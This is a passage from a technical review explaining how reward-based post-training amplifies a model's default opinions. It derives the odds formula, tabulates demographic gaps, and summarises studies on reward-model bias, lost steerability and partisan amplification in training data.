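
With only two answers, let b be the probability of the first one before training, p its probability afterwards, and Δ its advantage in reward. Leaving out a constant, the quantity to maximise is

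pΔ − (1/β) [p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b))]

Setting its derivative with respect to p to zero gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(b/(1 − b)) + βΔ

and therefore

p/(1 − p) = b/(1 − b) × exp(βΔ)

Training thus multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(βΔ), so even a small advantage becomes overwhelming when β is large.

Suppose 55% of people prefer the first answer to the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way to turn comparisons into rewards, the first answer's reward is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The table shows how often the trained model would give the first answer if, before training, it gave that answer 50% of the time when it had no information about the user, 40% of the time to users from group A, and 60% of the time to users from group B.

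| β | No information | Group A | Group B | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 20.0 points |
| 1 | 55.0% | 44.9% | 64.7% | 19.8 points |
| 4 | 69.1% | 59.8% | 77.0% | 17.2 points |
| 10 | 88.1% | 83.2% | 91.8% | 8.6 points |
| 20 | 98.2% | 97.4% | 98.8% | 1.4 points |

At β = 1, the default matches the 55% of people who prefer the first answer. At β = 20, the model gives that answer almost every time, and the difference between the groups nearly vanishes. The example assumes the reward is the same whoever is asking. If the reward model gave the second answer a higher score for users in group A, training would widen the gap instead. The formula describes the best possible result for each prompt, which real training only approximates.

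### Whose opinions reward models favour

Whether training preserves adaptation depends partly on whether the reward changes with the user. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models on survey questions answered by 60 groups of Americans. Elle converted each model's scores for the possible answers into probabilities and compared them with each group's answers.

The reward models ranked the groups in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best. Elle tried describing a group in the prompt with a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a question about the attribute followed by its answer. These additions had little effect, with effect sizes between 0.064 and 0.148, and most models matched the groups better without them. A reward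 model that barely responds to a description of the user can give a language model little reward for adapting, and its fixed preferences would push every user's answers the same way, as in the table above. Elle did not train any language models to test this.

The preference for less educated groups appears to partly contradict Occhipinti and colleagues, who found that all 23 models matched college-educated annotators best on average across the three tasks. On offensiveness alone, however, 9 of their 12 tuned models best matched people with a high school education or less. Agreement among the reward models was also much lower for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30) than for income (0.91).

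Elle's method may have favoured groups whose opinions are evenly divided. A reward model whose scores lie close together produces nearly equal probabilities, which match these groups better than groups that mostly agree. A control for this, such as mode accuracy, would show how much of the ranking reflects the content of the opinions. Most of the data dates from the third quarter of 2024, so the results may not apply to current reward models.

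### Training towards one side of a disagreement

A model can have a one-sided default and still take another view when asked. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether training that produces such a default also reduces steerability, which is how reliably a model adopts a perspective the prompt asks for. The test questions were everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question belonged to one of six cultural dimensions, including individualism versus collectivism.

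They trained GPT-4.1 mini and versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of a dimension at a time, using 1,417 questions and keeping another 1,536 for testing. All three received supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 mini also received direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and Llama also received reinforcement learning from human feedback.

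Early in the first pass through the data, supervised fine-tuning led the models to choose the trained side on nearly all the test questions. With more training, they increasingly failed to choose the other side when the prompt told them to. A weaker penalty for moving away from the original model made this failure worse under both DPO and reinforcement learning. The effects extended to subjects left out of the training, such as work and family, and to answers in the models' own words, although steerability declined later in those answers than in choices from a list. Some models could still argue for the other side after they had stopped choosing it from a list.

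The formula for reward training explains the one-sided default more directly than it explains the loss of steerability, because it applies to each prompt separately. It could explain both if the learned preference carries over to prompts that request the other side. Suppose a model originally gives the requested answer with odds of 99 to 1, and training multiplies the odds of the opposite answer by 55, as it does at β = 20. The odds of the requested answer fall to 1.8 to 1, and somewhat stronger training would make the opposite answer more likely.

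Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models could still tell which answer belonged to which side. For example, they asked a model to identify the collectivist answer instead of telling it to choose that answer. On most questions where steering failed, the models also failed to identify the right answer. On a smaller number, they identified it but did not choose it when told to.

They also briefly trained the finished Llama models to recognise the answers for both sides. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models largely kept their one-sided defaults. This suggests that developers could repair steerability without changing the default. It doesn't prove that the loss of recognition caused the loss of steerability, because the two kinds of prompt had similar wording, so practice on one may have helped with the other.

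These controlled experiments used deliberately one-sided training. Dierking and colleagues say the experiments don't describe deployed models, whose training combines many goals. Occhipinti and colleagues' tuned models still responded to profiles, but often too strongly or in the wrong direction. One-sided training can explain why a model ignores a requested perspective, but not why it exaggerates one.

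Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to prevent one-sided defaults. The developer sets a target for how often each perspective should appear, and training balances this target against the reward. In the simplest case, the resulting share of each perspective is proportional to

(share under ordinary training)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α

where α runs from 0, which ignores the target, to 1, which enforces it. If ordinary training gives one view 98.2% of the time and the target is an even split, α = 0.5 lowers its share to about 88%. In two preliminary experiments, a practical version of the method raised the reward on one dimension while moving the mix of views on another closer to its target. The method controls the default, and whether it also preserves steerability remains untested.

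### Uneven opinions in the training data

Training data usually contains a mixture of views. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied that mixture using survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They built 11 training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They then trained three base models with supervised fine-tuning, alone or followed by DPO, GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers), or both in either order.

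All five training sequences amplified the imbalance on questions covered by the training data. A model trained on 70% Democratic answers, for instance, sided with Democrats on more than 70% of the questions on which it sided with either group. On other questions, the models' preferences shifted in the same direction, but less. Amplification persisted when the researchers counted the probability of every answer, so it wasn't only a result of counting each model's most likely answer.

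Amplification was weakest when training ended with GRPO, and stronger after supervised fine-tuning alone or when DPO came last. Supervised fine-tuning uses no rewards, so the growth of small reward differences can't be the only cause of amplification. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always make it worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that when most of the sampled answers agree, their rewards hardly differ, which leaves GRPO little to learn from. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their preferences stayed close to the proportions in the data.

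How hard it was to remove a preference depended on the training methods used. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, a second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture restored the balance whatever the model had learned before. With DPO, an even mixture left the model close to its original preference, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing answers. In some training sequences that included GRPO, no mixture restored the balance.

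Models with the same measured preference could also differ in how readily they changed their answers when instructed to. Liu and colleagues told models to disregard earlier instructions and choose the other group's answer. Models that had stayed balanced through two stages of training switched in 58% of cases. Those that had favoured Republicans after both stages switched in 2%, and those that had favoured Democrats after both switched in 14%. Models that had first learned a preference and then lost it also rarely switched (5% to 7%), even though their final preferences looked balanced. A test of the finished model's default answers would not distinguish them from models that had been balanced throughout.

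These experiments measure which group a model agrees with by default, not how it responds when a user states a party or an education level. A model that agrees equally with Democrats and Republicans on average could still give users from both parties the same answers. The results also show that the source of a model's preference can be hard to trace. Liu and colleagues used their partisan models to answer general-knowledge, common-sense and mathematics questions, then trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models picked up the political, educational or religious leaning of the model that supplied the answers, although the training data contained no opinion questions.
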